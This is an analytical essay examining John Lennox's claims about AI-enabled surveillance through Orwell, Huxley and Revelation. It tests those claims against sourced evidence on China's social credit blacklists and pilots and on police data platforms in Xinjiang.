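# John Lennox on AI surveillance, China's social credit system, and Orwell versus Huxley

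## Lennox's warning and the two novels behind it

John Lennox is emeritus professor of mathematics at the University of Oxford and a Christian apologist, a public defender of Christian belief. He has debated the atheists Richard Dawkins, Christopher Hitchens and Peter Singer. Since 2020 he has also written and lectured on artificial intelligence, repeatedly warning about surveillance. He argues that computer systems already in use let a government watch and control a whole population cheaply. He says China already does this through its social credit system (a collection of official records, blacklists and rewards) and its policing of the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang. Western democracies have the same equipment, but no central government controls it yet. Lennox frames the danger with two English novels. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), people lose their freedom through force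 and surveillance, while in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), they give it up willingly for pleasure. Lennox thinks both are now happening.

In *2084*, Lennox (2020) told readers that his professional background was in mathematics and the philosophy of science. He defended writing about AI, which is outside his field, on the ground that people can hold a valid opinion about privacy without knowing how to program a purchase tracker. That argument is fair for ethical questions, but it gives less support to the factual claims that make up much of his surveillance warning, such as what a Chinese official can see on a screen or what penalty follows.

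The chemist Peter Atkins, an atheist and a regular opponent of Lennox, suggested the title *2084* on the way to a debate. Lennox said in Bible Gateway's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, an interview about the book, that he wanted the title to recall Orwell because the world was already adopting invasive surveillance. The 2020 edition covers surveillance in a chapter on the drawbacks of existing AI. The expanded edition, *2084 and the AI Revolution* (2024), gives it a whole chapter, "Big Brother Meets Big Data". According to The Daily Declaration's *John Lennox on AI*, the book grew from 239 pages to 359. *God, AI and the End of History* (2025) is a commentary on the biblical Book of Revelation and puts surveillance in a theological frame. Lennox has complained that its title misleads people into taking it for his latest book on AI, and said the publishers liked the passages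 on technology and wanted them on the cover.

### Narrow AI and the knife

Lennox distinguishes narrow AI, which does one task that normally needs human intelligence, from artificial general intelligence, which would do everything a human mind can do and which he regards as much more speculative. In his usual example of narrow AI, doctors label a million X-rays of diseased lungs, and a program compares a new patient's X-ray with them to produce a likely diagnosis, often a better one than the local hospital would give. Facial recognition works in a similar way with labelled faces, and neither program understands anything.

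Lennox's warning does not have to depend on any forecast about superintelligence. When Christopher Reese interviewed him for *Christianity Today* in 2020, Lennox said that the rogue machines of film were a long way off, but that the AI already in use gave enough cause for "huge ethical concern". The reasoning is clearest in a letter that Lennox prints from Danny Crookes, a computer engineer at Queen's University Belfast. Crookes wrote that the technologies that worry people are not very intelligent, and that their power comes from handling vast amounts of data, building profiles of individuals and finding patterns across a population. Nazi and Communist states did the same thing by hand, on a smaller scale. On this view, AI has made an old practice easier. More general systems, such as the language models that Lennox discusses in his later interviews, would probably make it easier still,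 since they can read messages as well as match faces.

Crude systems can also do harm by being wrong. Lennox cites a two-year review of more than 1,000 studies on faces and emotions, which found no support for the idea that a standard expression reveals a particular feeling, as a smile is supposed to reveal happiness or a scowl anger. Companies still sell security software that they say can read emotions, and Lennox points out the possible consequences for people it misreads.

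Lennox compares the technology to a sharp knife, which a surgeon can use to save a life and a murderer to end one. He made the comparison in interviews from 2020, 2022 and 2026, and it keeps the blame on people. It also understates his own case. A knife in a surgeon's drawer threatens nobody, but if a city installs a network of cameras to catch robbers, whoever runs the city next can use it without new equipment. Lennox seems to have recognized some of this. In February 2026 he told Peter Saunders, head of the International Christian Medical and Dental Association, that the tool is neutral only "in a sense". He said that operators and systems are closely bound together, and that the principles inside a system are those of its makers (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

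### How control works in the two novels

Orwell set *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in a London ruled by the Party, whose leader, Big Brother, looks down from posters. Every Party member lives with a telescreen, a television that also watches and listens and that most of them cannot switch off. Nobody can tell when the Thought Police are looking, so everyone has to behave as if they always were. The police hunt for wrong beliefs as well as wrong acts, and a nervous expression may be enough to incriminate someone. Winston Smith, who rewrites old newspapers so that the past agrees with the Party, starts a diary and a love affair. The police arrest him. His interrogator tortures him until he can believe that two and two make five, then sends him to Room 101, where each prisoner meets the thing he fears most. Winston is threatened with rats and begs his captors to use them on his lover instead, and by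 the end of the novel he loves Big Brother.

In *Brave New World*, the state begins conditioning its citizens before they are able to object. The World State grows people in bottles and sorts them into castes, stunting the lower ones before birth. Children hear recordings in their sleep that teach them to be glad of their caste and its duties. Adults have plentiful casual sex, no families, and soma, a drug that removes unhappiness without a hangover. The rulers need little surveillance because hardly anyone wants anything the state doesn't already supply. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, compares the novels on the TeachPrivacy blog and quotes Huxley's later foreword, in which Huxley writes that an efficient totalitarian state would not have to coerce its slaves because they would love their servitude.

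Both novels combine coercion and pleasure as methods of control. Most of Orwell's population are "proles", whom the Party barely watches and keeps quiet with beer, football, cheap films and a lottery. Huxley's police break up a riot by spraying soma vapour, and the state exiles its few real dissenters to islands.

Huxley briefly taught Orwell French at Eton in 1917, and on 21 October 1949 he wrote to thank him for a copy of Nineteen Eighty-Four. In the letter, which Letters of Note reprints in full, Huxley praised the book but doubted that a policy of "the boot-on-the-face" could go on indefinitely. He thought rulers would find ways of governing that took less effort, and would learn within a generation that conditioning infants and hypnotising adults with drugs worked better than clubs and prisons. He expected the world of Nineteen Eighty-Four to turn into something more like that of Brave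 New World. No government rules by hypnosis, but his reasoning that rulers would prefer methods requiring less effort has held up better. In a later television interview, which Solove also transcribes, Huxley quoted the old saying that you can do everything with bayonets except sit on them.

The American media critic Neil Postman made the contrast famous. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, Postman (1985) wrote that Orwell feared rulers who would ban books and hide the truth, while Huxley feared that nobody would want to read a book and that the truth would drown in irrelevance. Postman was writing about television, and he concluded that tyrants censor because they assume that the public can tell serious talk from entertainment and cares about the difference. Where all politics has become a joke, they have no need to censor.

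Lennox takes the contrast from Postman and credits him, quoting the passage at length in the opening chapter of the first edition of *2084*. The quotation ends just before the sentence in Postman's foreword that says his book is about the possibility "that Huxley, not Orwell, was right". Gollmer (2026) notes in *Review of John C. Lennox's Book 2084 and the AI Revolution* that the 2024 edition begins with another of Postman's books, *Technopoly*.

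### Both at once

Lennox suspects that Orwell and Huxley were both right. In 2022 an interviewer asked him what influence the two novels had had. He answered, in the C.S. Lewis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impacts on Humanity*, that Orwell thought technology would oppress us, Huxley thought we would fall in love with it, and society seems to be getting both: "We fall in love with it, and it eventually takes us prisoner." Four years later he told Saunders, a little more tentatively, that he suspected both were happening at the same time. His example was his own smartphone, a tracker that he carries voluntarily and likes.

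Lennox warns of both oppression and seduction, unlike his two predecessors. Huxley expected seduction to replace oppression, and Postman thought Americans had watched for oppression when they should have watched for seduction. Whether Lennox improves on them depends on what he means by "both".

Lennox's thesis could mean only that Orwell's and Huxley's nightmares each exist somewhere. Keen reached that conclusion in the 2022 essay *Whose Nightmare Are We Living In*, writing that America was amusing itself to death on TikTok while Xi Jinping built a Big Brother state in China. Yaziji (2025) sorts the uses of AI similarly, placing China under Orwell and the West under Huxley, but admits that this oversimplifies. If Lennox's thesis meant only this, it would be true but not very interesting, since countries differ.

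In his line about falling in love and becoming a prisoner, Lennox also claims that the two routes work on the same people and that one feeds the other. At least part of this claim has a plausible mechanism. Orwell's Party had to put a telescreen in every member's home, but people now buy phones themselves, keep them charged and take them to bed because they enjoy using them, and the phones record that use. Companies can then use the records to make their next offer harder to refuse. TikTok chooses clips for each user by logging what that user watches, so Keen was surely wrong to describe it as entertainment that had given up harvesting its users' data. Huxley's rulers could skip such logging because they had made their citizens to a pattern, but a company that has to please millions of different people must observe them. Solove faults both novelists for concentrating on governments and leaving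 out companies, and argues that nobody can restrain state surveillance without also restraining commercial surveillance.

So pleasure and surveillance do reinforce each other, but they lead to the prison, Lennox's last step, only if someone with the power to punish obtains the records and uses them. Laws and governments differ a great deal on that. Several of the examples he gave Saunders fall well short of this point. Addictive pornography and feeds that keep teenagers scrolling may do serious damage, but a teenager who cannot put down a phone has not yet lost any political liberty. Oppression can also happen without pleasure, as when police in Xinjiang, by Lennox's own account, make Uyghurs hand over their phones for scanning.

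Huxley and Postman raise a further difficulty for Lennox, because both treated force and amusement as alternative means of control. If amusement pacifies people, a government has less reason to pay for police as well. Cheap AI offers a partial answer, though Lennox does not spell it out. Huxley thought rulers would give up force because it was wasteful, and automated surveillance removes some of that waste. A computer can pick out suspects, but the government must still pay for cells and guards.

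Another danger is that the two novels can be made to fit any evidence. Lennox told Saunders that a lot of Chinese people reportedly love the social credit system, and called this chilling. Their apparent approval counts for Huxley, but hatred would have counted for Orwell. This reading overlooks the duller possibility that they find the system useful. Lennox also often mentions a motive that belongs to neither book, the exchange of privacy for security. A shopkeeper who welcomes a police camera because of burglars is neither cowering before the state nor drugged with pleasure. Whether the trade is reasonable depends on the details.

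The stronger form of Lennox's thesis is worth testing because it predicts that data people give up for pleasure or convenience will end up with authorities who use it against them. It would count against Lennox if a country's companies collected a great deal of data but its courts kept the police from getting it, or if a police state got nearly all its data by compulsion.

### The monster and Babylon

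Lennox finds the same pairing in a much older text, Revelation, the last book of the New Testament. It is a series of visions addressed to seven first-century churches in what is now Turkey, and he says its monsters stand for empires or their leaders, possibly both. When Saunders asked him about Orwell and Huxley, he found the brutal side of the future in the monster and the seductive side in "Mystery Babylon the Great", a beautiful and faithless woman, adding "whatever that is". He also noted that the monster tries to control the woman. In the biblical text it eventually turns on her and destroys her, which fits his idea of a love affair that ends in captivity better than the novels do.

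Lennox's most specific parallel concerns money. In Revelation 13 a second monster makes the world worship the first. It has a speaking image built, which has those who refuse to worship killed, and it forces everyone to take a mark on the right hand or forehead, without which they can't buy or sell. Lennox compares this to a scenario in the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), in which an AI called Prometheus gains control of the world's economy and everyone has to wear a security bracelet that works like an Apple Watch. The bracelet records its wearer's movements and speech, and can inject a lethal toxin on central command. In *2084* Lennox suggests that the mark might be an implanted chip or something like Tegmark's bracelet, and wonders in passing whether the image identifies its victims by facial recognition. In *How should Christians respond to Artificial Intelligence?*, a review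 of *2084*, Costi notes that Lennox compares fictional dictators, including Big Brother and Huxley's World Controllers, to the biblical beast. Evangelicals Now's *AI 'scarily parallels Biblical prophecy'* (2025) reported that Lennox asked in a 2025 article for *The Times* whether the power in Revelation 13 could be "a diabolical AI system".

On its face, Lennox's argument is only that the many people who take Tegmark's scenarios seriously should be willing to look at a similar one in the Bible, particularly as the modern version comes from writers with no Christian purpose. But Tegmark offers a range of possible futures to think about, and a likeness between two imagined worlds is no evidence that either will come about. The sources may not be independent either, since the mark of the beast is one of the best-known images in Western culture and an unbeliever can borrow it without noticing.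 Lennox also cites the unnamed founder of a large technology company, who agreed with him that AI is heading towards a totalitarian world state. By Lennox's own account, this man has a biblical background and has been speaking publicly about the Apocalypse.

Christians have made such identifications before, finding the beast in various popes, Napoleon and Hitler, and the mark in bar codes and Social Security numbers. None of these held up. Lennox, who knows this history, told Reese that he was "very cautious" about linking AI to prophecy, and told Saunders that attempts to pin everything down had wrecked Revelation's credibility. He also calls guessing at the number 666 fruitless. But he was less cautious when Saunders asked whether technology now made an economy based on allegiance more plausible, replying that it was "already operating" in China.

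Lennox's defence is that prophecy has near and distant fulfilments. Rome was Revelation's monster for the Christians it killed, other empires have been since, and a final one will come. On this reading, a failed guess does not discredit the text, but any sufficiently oppressive government can qualify as the monster. In *2084* he adds that when the last world ruler appears, nobody will have to guess, and working out the number will be "a simple retrospective check". If so, readers cannot use Revelation to identify beforehand which database or camera network to fear.

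## China's social credit system: Lennox's account and the evidence

Lennox gives his fullest account of social credit in the 2024 edition of *2084*. He repeats most of it in his 2025 commentary on Revelation, in a passage that Bill Muehlenberg reprints at length in *Communism, Tyranny and Our AI Future*. In both books, each citizen has an identity number and starts with a stock of points, "say, 300". People gain points for paying debts and fines on time, taking public transport, keeping fit, giving blood, volunteering, or reporting someone seen with a lot of foreign currency. In the 2025 book, they lose points for driving badly, buying too many video games, failing to visit their parents, letting a dog off its lead, sharing anti-government writing, or complaining. A high total brings better jobs, mortgages and school places, and lower utility bills. People with a low total can be denied flights,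 restaurants or a credit card, and may be denounced on a public screen as a "discredited person". In the 2024 book, as quoted by The Daily Declaration, Lennox says much of the control relies on facial recognition, using images that millions of cameras send to a central computing centre.

Lennox's most serious warning is that "if and when" the social credit system is standardised, digitalised and ubiquitous, it will take the world a step closer to a dictatorship, possibly a global one. Readers could easily miss this condition because he describes the points and penalties in the present tense.

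Lennox's certainty has also varied. In 2022 he told the C.S. Lewis Institute that people in the system are "monitored all the time" and that it was "actually working now". A year later, in The Singju Post's *John Lennox Unlocks the Truth about AI, Consciousness, and God*, he acknowledged "very different views" of how far China had got, but still thought it "quite clear" that people gained and lost points for behaviour seen by facial recognition cameras. In February 2026 he told Saunders that the system was very complex and "only working on certain parts", with the hope of extending it to the whole country (The Singju Post has the transcript). The later statements are more careful, but they still describe a single, partly built points scheme. China has several separate schemes under one name, and most of them do not use points.

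### Lists, files and points

In *Social Credit And Digital Governance*, Rogier Creemers (2020) traces the idea of social credit to the early 2000s, when Chinese leaders worried that unpaid debts, ignored court rulings and counterfeit goods would hold back the economy. The sociologist Lin Junyue proposed pooling records on people and businesses and attaching rewards and punishments to them. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its first guidelines in 2007. In 2014 it published the planning outline that made the system famous. The outline covered government, the market, social services and the courts, and set 2020 as the deadline for a first phase.

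The outline called for databases, blacklists of offenders and "redlists" of people and companies with good records. Neither the outline nor any other high-level document contains a personal score, according to Jeremy Daum in *Untrustworthy*. Daum runs China Law Translate, which publishes English versions of Chinese legal texts. Foreign journalists, however, often expected a single national system to start in 2020.

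The best-known penalties come from a blacklist that the Supreme People's Court set up in October 2013 for people who ignore judgments, usually over debts. By June 2018, courts had added 10.59 million people and companies to it, according to China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018). Those listed cannot buy plane tickets, travel by high-speed train or serve as company executives. Daum says the restrictions on air travel and other expensive purchases are essentially unique to this list, so the grounded traveller in Lennox's account is probably a debtor. Like Lennox, Xiao Qiang, a human rights advocate and researcher at Berkeley, blamed points, writing in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019) that poor scores had restricted air travel for more than 11 million people. That figure is close to the total for the court list.

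The court list has recently begun to shrink. Zhitong Finance (2025) reported that courts added 2.457 million entries in 2024 and removed 2.821 million. The top court called this the first decline in a decade, according to China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025).

Regulators also keep their own blacklists. If a company sells tainted food, the food regulator can blacklist it, and agreements between agencies then allow other authorities to count the listing against it, for instance when it applies to trade securities. Chinese leaders have summed up the principle as "Once proven untrustworthy, restrictions should apply everywhere". In practice, the agencies have been bad at sharing data. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee for MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, found that only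 10 to 25 percent of the entries in various sector databases reached the central ones.

Most of this system is aimed at companies. Each company has a file with its basic details, permits, penalties, irregularities and any listings. About 1.1 percent of companies were on a blacklist in 2019. Companies have no single score either, because national and local platforms rate them differently. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reported in April that the State Council is trying to unify the rules, partly so that small firms can borrow more easily.

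Official points for individuals exist only in local pilots. About 19 of China's roughly 330 cities have one, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, which summarises research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas. Drinhausen and Brussee compare the typical scheme to an airline's loyalty programme: joining is voluntary, and residents with low scores miss out only on minor rewards. About 5 percent of people in Xiamen had activated an account, and 15 percent in Hangzhou. The political scientist Genia Kostka warns in MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* that showcases such as Rongcheng, in Shandong province, make the ordinary pilot seem more advanced than it is.

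Some pilots are much stricter. Liu and Rona-Tas studied a county-level city of a million people, which they call by the pseudonym "Meritown". Under its 2019 rules, every adult starts with 1,000 points and a grade of A, and 389 rules can raise or lower that grade on a scale from AAA to D. Volunteering for 300 hours earns 50 points, the same number a resident loses for abusing a family member. The city watches officials more closely than anyone else. They can lose points for playing cards at work and must earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion.

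China's best-known score is Sesame Credit, a private system run by Alibaba, the shopping and payments group. It gives people with high scores perks such as renting things without a deposit. Xiao reports that it collects data on people's friends, shopping and social media remarks. Early plans for the official system included technology companies, but the government later left them out because it feared side effects and a public backlash. The penalty Lennox describes for mixing with the wrong people may come partly from accounts of Sesame Credit, because Creemers found that the official system does not rate anyone by the conduct of friends or relatives.

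### The rules since 2025

In March 2025, the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued new guidelines with 23 measures. The law professor Larry Catá Backer provides the Chinese text and a rough translation in a blog post, *中共中央办公厅国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025). Under the guidelines, local governments may evaluate individuals, but may use the results only as a reference when offering rewards. They may not use private information or information unrelated to credit. Any penalty that takes away a right must be based on a law or regulation. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) noted that the new rules still do not create a universal score.

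The guidelines also extend the system by making data sharing between departments the default and adding blacklists for property, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts. Local regulations still count as a legal basis for penalties, so cities have some room to create their own penalties.

China has been slow to pass a national social credit law. Officials circulated a first draft for internal review in December 2020 and published draft legislation in November 2022, but the 2025 guidelines still listed passing the law as a task. Meanwhile, the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that leads the system, issued new measures on "credit repair", the procedure for removing a bad record. It issued them on 20 November 2025, and they took effect on 1 April 2026, according to *Corporate Reputation in China*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. The agency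 and the central bank also keep national lists of the penalties and types of data that the system uses, and CMS reported that they released new drafts of both lists in February 2026.

The central bank offered a separate amnesty to small borrowers. According to Caixin Global's *The Economic Logic Behind China's Credit Amnesty* (2025), the bank would clear the record of overdue personal debts of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid them by 31 March 2026. A government that wanted to restrict as many people as possible would be unlikely to do this. The motive was more likely economic, since people with bad credit records find it harder to borrow.

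### A debtor and a drunk driver

Suppose a shopkeeper loses a lawsuit and ignores an order to pay a supplier 50,000 yuan. By law, the court must first establish whether the shopkeeper can pay. *Strictly distinguish between dishonest and incapable persons subject to enforcement* (GMT8 Press) describes how the Supreme People's Court tells judges to separate people who refuse to pay from those who have nothing left. If the shopkeeper has the money, the court can publish their name and identification details online, and they can no longer fly, take high-speed trains or run a company. They could also be prosecuted, though this is rare. *China courts step up enforcement, punish thousands for defying rulings* (Cao, 2026) reports that courts held 4,461 people criminally accountable for defying judgments in 2025. Once the shopkeeper pays, the court should take their name off the list.

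In practice, however, courts have listed people over debts of about 600 yuan alongside companies that defaulted on billions. Some public schools have refused places to the children of listed debtors, a punishment that goes beyond the list's purpose.

Suppose a neighbour pays every bill but is convicted of drunk driving in a city with a points scheme. In most pilot cities the neighbour has probably never joined the scheme and would notice no effect. In Meritown the conviction would drop someone from AAA to B and end the heating discount for top scorers. A resident who fell to D would face police monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 rule that personal evaluations serve only as a reference for rewards. The points would not stop the neighbour from flying. Daum observes that a drunk driver has much more to fear from the criminal penalty than from a lower score.

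### Which of Lennox's claims hold up

| Lennox's claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity numbers link the records of people and companies | Accurate | Officials had largely completed this by 2021 |
| People can lose flights and job opportunities | Accurate for blacklists | Courts and regulators impose these penalties for breaking legal duties, whatever a person's points |
| The authorities shame offenders in public | Accurate | Courts publish debtors' names online |
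| Volunteering and donations earn points, and high scorers get cheaper utilities | True of some pilots | Meritown has all of these |
| Complaining costs points | True of some pilots | Meritown penalises people who petition the government |
| Every citizen has a points total | Unsupported | No national score exists, and 300 is only Lennox's illustration |
| Jaywalking and video games cost points | Unsupported as a general rule | Weihai left jaywalking out of its scheme, and Suzhou's plan to penalise gamers failed |
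| Facial recognition drives much of the system | Unsupported | Officials rely on administrative records and human reports |

The claim about facial recognition matters most, because Lennox presents social credit as an example of what narrow AI can already do. Creemers found that the system used no machine learning and no data from shopping or social media. Drinhausen and Brussee called it the least digitised of China's monitoring projects, and found officials keeping records in Excel worksheets and exchanging them over the messaging app WeChat. In Meritown, neighbourhood and village committee staff report on everyday conduct such as rubbish disposal. These findings mostly date from 2019 to 2022, and AI has improved considerably since then. However, the 2025 guidelines do not mention cameras, facial recognition or AI, although they recommend research on blockchain.

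Cameras can still contribute to social credit indirectly. Meritown takes data from the traffic police, so a driver caught on camera driving dangerously could eventually lose points. Creemers put the number of cameras in China at about 500 million in 2020. But he distinguishes surveillance, which gathers new information about people, from social credit, which combines records that the government already holds, whereas Lennox conflates the two.

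The system still does harm despite Lennox's mistake, mainly because officials link their files and agree to punish people jointly. A government could do this with very little AI. This fits Crookes's point about vast amounts of data better than it fits the cameras and the central computing centre in *2084*.

### Do Chinese people love it?

Lennox's best case for Huxley is that social credit is popular, for which he told Saunders there was "strong evidence". The best-known survey seems at first to support him. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, found high approval across all groups. According to her article for MERICS, she surveyed 2,209 people between February and April 2018, a sample representative of Chinese internet users aged 14 to 65. She found that 80 percent approved of social credit systems, 19 percent were neutral and 1 percent disapproved.

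More than 80 percent of Kostka's respondents used a commercial scheme, most often Sesame Credit, while only 7 percent knew that they were in a local government pilot. Even in pilot areas, only 11 percent knew. The respondents were therefore mostly familiar with a private score that gave them perks. Since most of them were unaware of the official points scheme, they could hardly have come to love it.

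Respondents also had practical reasons for approving. They thought social credit would make companies more honest in a country with frequent food scandals and internet scams, and 72 percent said a company's rating had influenced what they bought. Lennox reports this fairly in his 2025 book, writing that people see the system as improving quality of life and closing regulatory gaps. He then describes their approval as an instinct to surrender freedom for security, which goes beyond the survey's findings. Many of Kostka's interviewees assumed that the security services could already access their data, so they may not have thought they were giving anything up.

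Approval was highest among wealthy, educated city dwellers, who have the most access to perks. That fits Lennox's idea of seduction fairly well. But *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of a later survey study by Liu, reports less support for social credit surveillance and punishment among Party members and others close to the state. They may resent the extra scrutiny, which in Meritown falls hardest on officials. In a survey by a *China Youth Daily* research centre, 83.9 percent of respondents feared being blacklisted without their knowledge.

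Kostka acknowledges that people living under an authoritarian government may not tell a pollster what they think. They may also not know what the social credit system can do. Xu, Kostka and Cao tested this possibility in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, using a 2019 experiment with 750 students at three elite universities. Some students read about social credit being used to punish a drunk driver who had caused an accident, some about it being used to punish a citizen who had criticised the government, some about both, and a control group about neither.

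Stanford SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* reports that information about political punishment reduced support for the system by 12 percent, while information about keeping order did not increase it. The drop was larger among students who got their information only from state media. The researchers also read 646 state media reports on social credit and found that 2.8 percent were negative. Only one sentence in one of them mentioned political repression.

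So part of the public's approval depends on people not knowing about the repression. This fits poorly with Lennox's use of Huxley, because hiding the truth from people is Orwell's method. But the effect was modest. Average support in the experiment was 7.5 out of 10, and a 12 percent fall leaves it well above the middle of the scale. Elite students are also a poor guide to the whole country. Many Chinese people probably welcome social credit, as Lennox says, but "love" is too strong a word for approving of something that seems useful and that most people know little about.

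### Punishing dissent without a score

Lennox has a good reply, which is that a government can use blacklists and shared records to punish its critics without a national score. In 2020 officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school to protest compulsory teaching in Mandarin. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient. In Meritown, 71 offences immediately lower a person's grade. Political acts are the largest group of these, and two-thirds of them involve petitioning the local government, which is legal. At least ten local governments have written punishments for petitioners and protesters into their schemes.

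The system mostly enforces existing laws, as its defenders often point out, but those laws include censorship rules, and Daum asks whether the real problem is the enforcement or the unjust laws themselves. Victims also have few remedies. Researchers at the University of Cologne found that a quarter of the sector blacklist rules and most of the provincial ones had no procedure for notifying people. Xiao adds that China has no independent courts to restrain the government. The 2025 guidelines combine the planned internet blacklist with closer credit supervision of livestreamers and independent social media accounts, which may increase the risk for people who speak out online.

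Lennox's condition about a standardised and digitalised system is therefore worth taking seriously, although standardisation has so far partly limited the harms he fears. Local officials invented many of the worst rules, and the central government has restricted some of them, for instance by banning punishments for low scores. But the central government can also lift these restrictions. Creemers, who thinks most Western accounts of social credit are wrong, still warned that centralising the system while surveillance expanded would give the state more capacity for intrusive control.

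However, the Chinese state mainly uses other systems for political policing, which are more secretive and less bound by law. Drinhausen and Brussee list several, including the national camera projects and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data system in Xinjiang. Lennox's description of cameras watching people and computers deciding whom to punish fits those systems much better than it fits social credit.

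## Facial recognition and the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, a region of north-western China about the size of Iran, is home to some 10 million Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. Lennox describes their treatment in his 2025 book, in a passage that Muehlenberg reprints. He writes that the authorities record every movement and conversation, and that identity cards store DNA information and a "reliability status". People can be arrested if their status falls. Streets have cameras every few metres. Many recognise faces, some read emotions, and some, "we are told", identify people by their walk with over 90 percent accuracy. Lennox says this surveillance determines who goes to the re-education centres, which held over 1.5 million Uyghurs as of 2021. He likens the "Black Room", where guards torture inmates out of sight, to Orwell's Room 101. He adds that many Chinese people approve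 of social credit, but the Uyghurs do not welcome any of this.

### The Police Cloud

In the 2020 edition of *2084*, Lennox also cited the Police Cloud, which he said monitors people to place them in one of seven categories. *China* (2017), by the New York advocacy group Human Rights Watch, lists these categories and draws on police tender documents from Shandong, Jiangsu and Tianjin in eastern China. The Ministry of Public Security applies the categories to "focus personnel": petitioners, people who "undermine stability", people involved in terrorism, major criminals, people involved with drugs, wanted persons, and people with mental health problems who "tend to cause disturbances". The police therefore search everyone's data for people in these groups, rather than sorting the whole population into them as a reader of Lennox might suppose. People in these groups have no legal way to find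 out that they are on a list or to contest it.

The city of Weihai planned to combine 63 types of police data with 115 types from other departments and industries, including patient records and the declared contents of parcels. Police in Jinan wanted to find anyone who had gone to an internet café more than twice with a person of concern. Tianjin's system was meant to track "Uyghurs from South Xinjiang" on a map. Police in Xuzhou bought navigation and shopping records that companies had collected. These purchases are good evidence for the stronger form of Lennox's thesis, since people had produced the records for their own convenience. It is less clear how well the Police Cloud worked in 2017. Other agencies resisted sharing data, officers entered incomplete information, and few of them could analyse it.

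### How software recognises faces, walks and moods

A facial recognition program first finds a face in an image and crops it, usually turning it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then converts the cropped face into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Its developers have trained it on labelled photographs until two pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The program compares the new vector, *a*, with a stored one, *b*, often by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

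*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The closer *s* is to 1, the more alike the faces are. The operator sets a threshold, and the program reports a match when *s* reaches it. With a higher threshold, the program reports fewer false matches but misses more of the people the operator is looking for.

Checking one identity is much easier than searching for many. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. That error rate hardly matters at a gate that compares each traveller with the photo on their own card. But if a street camera compares each passer-by with 10,000 stored faces, the chance of a false match rises to about 1 percent per person, so a crowd of 100,000 innocent people would set off about 1,000 false alerts.

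Police in Xinjiang check faces against identity cards, and some checkpoints also pick out listed people by face, card or phone. Campbell (2019), in *'The Entire System Is Designed to Suppress Us.'*, describes a facial recognition booth at a market in Hotan that had trouble recognizing the reporter's Western face. Women from the Han majority, waiting behind him, told the operator to let him through because he was "not a Uighur". Where guards already treat people differently by ethnicity, a technical error has much worse consequences for some people than for others.

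Gait recognition tracks how a person walks over many frames of video and compares the movement with stored patterns. It can work from behind or when someone covers their face, though a heavy bag or different shoes can change a person's walk. The head of Watrix, a Chinese company, told Campbell that its software worked from 50 metres away and that security services across China were using it, but these claims come from the company selling the software. Lennox's figure of over 90 percent also means little without the number of people in the database and the test conditions.

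Emotion recognition has a more basic problem than face search. A face search has a right answer, because the person either is or isn't the one in the stored photo, but emotion software has to infer a feeling from muscle movements, and people scowl when they are concentrating as well as when they are angry. A 2019 research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, which Lennox himself cites, found no reliable link between facial movements and feelings, and a sharper camera would not create one. Chinese companies still advertise the feature. *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) describes face software that supposedly checks expression and emotion along with age and gender. Given the review, Lennox should not have written that cameras in Xinjiang have the "capacity" to read emotion. They may well label people as angry or nervous, and police may act on the label,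 but the label doesn't reliably show what the person feels.

### From a flag to a camp

The best evidence on how Xinjiang's police use data concerns the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use with it and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the app. Human Rights Watch published the results in May 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The app dated from November 2017. The researchers could not log in to the central system, so they learned more about the officers' tasks than about that system.

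The IJOP tracks where residents go through cameras, checkpoints and "wifi sniffers", which pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones. Drivers must swipe their identity cards to buy petrol, and the system also draws on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officials collect much of the other data by hand. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 of them to visit households regularly, and some have to stay overnight in Muslim homes.

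Much of the flagging seems to follow simple rules. If the person filling a car with petrol is not its registered owner, the system sends an officer to find out why. Other triggers include using an unusual amount of electricity, leaving one's registered area without permission, staying abroad "too long" and having a phone that drops off the network. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. It also flags people if a relative has opened a new phone account. None of this requires much artificial intelligence, although the central computers may use more sophisticated methods.

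The officer receives a "mission" by phone, questions the person and fills in a form. When the mission concerns high electricity use, the officer chooses from a menu of explanations that includes new appliances, renovation and farming, and decides whether the police should investigate further. An alert at a checkpoint can carry one of three instructions: collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them at once.

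In a leaked bulletin, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), Xinjiang's Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command, a security body, reported that the system had flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Officials can hardly have investigated so many people properly in a week. The command complained of "mediocre handling" and wanted the people on the list pursued more thoroughly. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ, the journalists' consortium behind the leak, that the papers looked "very authentic".

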